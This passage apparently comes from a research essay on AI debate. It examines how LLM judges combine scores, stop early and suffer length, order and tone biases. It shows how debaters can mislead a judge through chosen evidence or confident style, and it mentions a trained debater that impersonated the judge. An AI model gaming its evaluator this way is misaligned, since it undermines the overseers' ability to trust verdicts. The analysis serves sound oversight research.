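Suppose five jurors then read the transcript, and three of them vote for Ben because of the meter.

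| Way of combining the exchanges | Ada | Ben | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 36 | 35 | Ada |
| Last exchange only | 7 | 15 | Ben |
| Jury vote | 2 | 3 | Ben |
| Number of CHAL rulings won, with τ = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | Draw |
| CHAL performance score | 0.08 | 0 | Ada |

For the CHAL rows, the scores are divided by 20 to fit CHAL's scale. This leaves the second exchange unresolved, and Ada wins on performance only because she gets a quarter of a point for defending in it.

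As in the debate about 1,001, the sum favors Ada because it can't give one decisive exchange enough weight. The last-exchange rule favors Ben only because he mentioned the meter last. If the storm had come up last instead, the rule would have favored Ada. A juror can give the meter as much weight as it deserves, but a vote ignores how sure the jurors are, so three jurors who are 51% sure outvote two who are 99% sure.

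D3's tie-break has the same problem. The paper's main text breaks ties by the judge's cumulative score, while its pseudocode uses the final score. If two jurors had voted for Ada, two for Ben and one for neither, Ada would have won under the first rule and Ben under the second.

Other simple ways of pooling the scores wouldn't help Ben. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) describes a software library that can combine several judges' scores by their mean, median or maximum. Applied to the scores from these three exchanges, each method favors Ada, the mean by 12 to 11.7, the median by 13 to 12 and the maximum by 16 to 15.

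Taking the maximum can also help the worse answer. Harrasse and colleagues analyze a one-round version that keeps the best score among each side's advocates, and they argue that this widens the gap between a better answer and a worse one. Their proof assumes that the better answer gains at least as much from the extra attempts. But suppose advocates for the better answer always score 15, while advocates for the worse one score 5 or 14 with equal probability. With one advocate each, the average gap is 5.5 points. With the best of three, it shrinks to 2.1, because the extra attempts raise only the worse answer's average score.

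Stopping early could make the choice of scoring rule irrelevant. Ada is ahead under every rule in the table after two exchanges, and a jury asked to decide then would not hear about the meter.

### When stopping at 95% is safe

Suppose a judge stops a debate as soon as its credence in either answer reaches 95%. If the judge is calibrated, meaning its credences match how often it is right given everything it has heard so far, it will on average be wrong in at most 5% of the debates it stops, however many turns it hears.

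The error rate is an average over questions. If one question in ten is hard, the judge could be wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 41% of the hard ones and still have an average error rate of 5%.

Developers also have to measure a judge's accuracy at the moment it stops, because a judge can be calibrated after each fixed number of rounds and still be overconfident when it stops early. Suppose that after the first round, a judge is 95% sure in 40 debates and right in 38 of them. After the second round, it is again 95% sure in 40 debates and right in 38, but 20 of these were also among the first 40, and it is right in all 20. It is therefore right in only 18 of the 20 new ones. A rule that stops each debate when the judge first reaches 95% would end 60 debates with 56 correct verdicts, an error rate of 6.7% instead of the 5% that the judge's confidence implies.

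Another guarantee doesn't depend on the judge's starting credence. It uses the likelihood ratio, the number by which evidence multiplies the judge's odds under Bayes' rule. The ratio in favor of the wrong answer after n turns is

Lₙ = (chance of turns 1 to n if the wrong answer were true) ÷ (chance of turns 1 to n given the right answer)

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved a result, now known as Ville's inequality, which implies that

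P(Lₙ ever reaches 20) ≤ 1/20

The 5% limit follows from an argument about fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, will have at most $1 on average. Their chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, because with a higher chance they could stop at $20 and average more than $1. When the probabilities are correct, the likelihood ratio for the wrong answer behaves like the gambler's money, so the limit holds however long the debate runs and however often the judge checks the ratio. By contrast, a researcher who repeats an ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate after each of five equal batches of data has about a 14% chance of at least one false positive.

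Suppose the judge hears randomly chosen witnesses who are each right 70% of the time. Each witness for an answer multiplies that answer's ratio by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, and each witness against it divides the ratio by 2.33. The ratio passes 20 when the answer has four more witnesses for it than against it. The chance that the wrong answer ever gets four ahead is (0.3 ÷ 0.7)⁴, or 3.4%.

For a judge who starts at 50%, a ratio of 20 means a credence of 95.2%. Kovařík and Carey's limit on the remaining arguments guarantees only that more turns wouldn't change the verdict, while Ville's inequality limits the chance of a wrong verdict to 5%. However, the inequality doesn't guarantee that the debate will end. If the evidence is weak, the ratio may take a very long time to reach 20, so a designer may need to set a maximum length and let the judge rule "undecided". If the judge has to pick a winner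 when the debate reaches that length, the 5% limit no longer applies.

### Debaters choose the evidence

Both guarantees hold only if the judge knows how likely each piece of evidence would be under each answer. As in feature debates, debaters can break this condition by choosing what the judge hears, even if they never lie.

Suppose 100 people saw a car leave an accident. The car was green, but 30 of them remember it as blue. Ben argues for blue and names four of the 30 in his opening statement. A judge who treats the four as randomly chosen calculates a ratio of 29.6, becomes 97% sure that the car was blue and stops before Ada has spoken. But the ratio should stay close to 1, because Ben could choose from all 100 witnesses and could find four who remember blue whichever color was right.

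If Ada and Ben instead take turns naming one witness each, neither gets more than one ahead until Ben runs out after naming 30. Ada is four ahead after 64 witnesses, and the judge stops with the right answer. Selection only delays the verdict here, but that depends on both sides having equal turns and enough time.

Developers could avoid modeling the debaters' choices by calibrating the judge on past debates with known answers. This works only while new debaters argue like the old ones, and training can change how they argue, as it did when Kenton's debater Alice learned to impersonate the judge. Credences may also drift during a debate. Giovannelli and Kent cite evidence that language models become more confident each round without becoming better calibrated.

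### What D3's stopping rule assumes

D3 can stop when the gap between the scores is stable, whether the gap is 2 points or 40. The gap isn't a likelihood ratio, and the rule doesn't convert it into a probability that the leading answer is better, so the rule has no error limit like the two above.

Harrasse and colleagues support their design with a mathematical model of the gap. They count the rounds in which the gap grew, and use a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain number between 0 and 1. If the gap grew in w of r rounds, then

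gap ~ Beta(α + w, β + r − w), with average (α + w) / (α + β + r)

where α and β are starting values. They prove that if this average approaches a true difference above zero, the gap will almost certainly end up close to that difference as the number of rounds grows without limit.

The model counts how often the gap grows but ignores its size. Suppose both starting values are 1. If Ada's lead grows every round, from 1 point to 5 over five rounds, the model's average is 6/7, or 0.86. If she goes 20 points ahead in the first round and stays there, the gap grows only once and the average is 2/7, or 0.29.

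The number can't be negative, so the model can't represent a debate in which the worse answer leads. The model's certainty also increases with every round, whatever the advocates say, because it treats the rounds as separate trials. But in D3, the judge sees its earlier scores and the advocates rewrite their arguments to suit its feedback. One prompt includes an instruction to aim for "more divergent scores in future rounds", so a growing gap between the scores may partly reflect the prompt.

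Even if the model were right, the theorem would have little relevance to early stopping, because it describes what happens after infinitely many rounds and most D3 debates stop by the second. The researchers measured D3's accuracy separately, so those results don't depend on the theorem. But the advocates in those tests were only following prompts and had not been trained to persuade this judge.

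### Biases that grow with every turn

Model judges can also respond to features of an argument that aren't evidence, such as its length, its place in the order and its tone.

Studies disagree on how strongly length biases judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a bias score below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested, and below 0.005 for 17 of them, but cautions that it used only one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring differences in length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found larger effects on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three judges favored the longer answer (+0.24 to +0.44), a Claude model leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral. For judges that handle images as well as text, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length was a bigger problem than order. Given these differences, a developer can't assume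 that one judge's bias applies to another.

Some recent judges show very little order bias. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 0.004 in *Reliability without Validity*. A common remedy for judges with this bias is to ask them twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, but *Judging the Judges* found that this lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on adversarial examples. D3 had more success with a jury, whose verdict stayed the same after a swap 90.1% of the time with five jurors and 81.7% with one. Assigning roles to the five jurors raised this to 94.8%.

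There is less evidence on confident style. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a bias toward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. It puts order bias at 5–15% and length bias at 10–20%, but calls the size of the style bias only "variable". It recommends scoring against fixed criteria, which D3 does.

These figures come from judges comparing finished answers, so they don't show whether scoring a debate turn by turn reduces the biases. In theory, it could reduce some and increase others. For example, if the judge always gives the first speaker one extra point and the debaters alternate who goes first, the extra points cancel after an even number of rounds, but stopping after an odd number leaves one debater with an extra point.

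A bonus for length or confidence adds up over the debate if the same debater gets it every round. Suppose two debaters argue equally well, but the judge gives the more confident one an average of one extra point per round. The gap between their scores also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 4 points per round. The confident debater leads 60% of the time after one round, 69% after four and 84% after sixteen, because the total bonus grows faster than the random variation. Averaging the scores instead of adding them doesn't change who leads.

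The same bias can defeat a stopping rule based on likelihood ratios. If a judge multiplies the ratio by 1.2 each time a debater sounds confident, 17 confident turns without evidence are enough to push it past 20.
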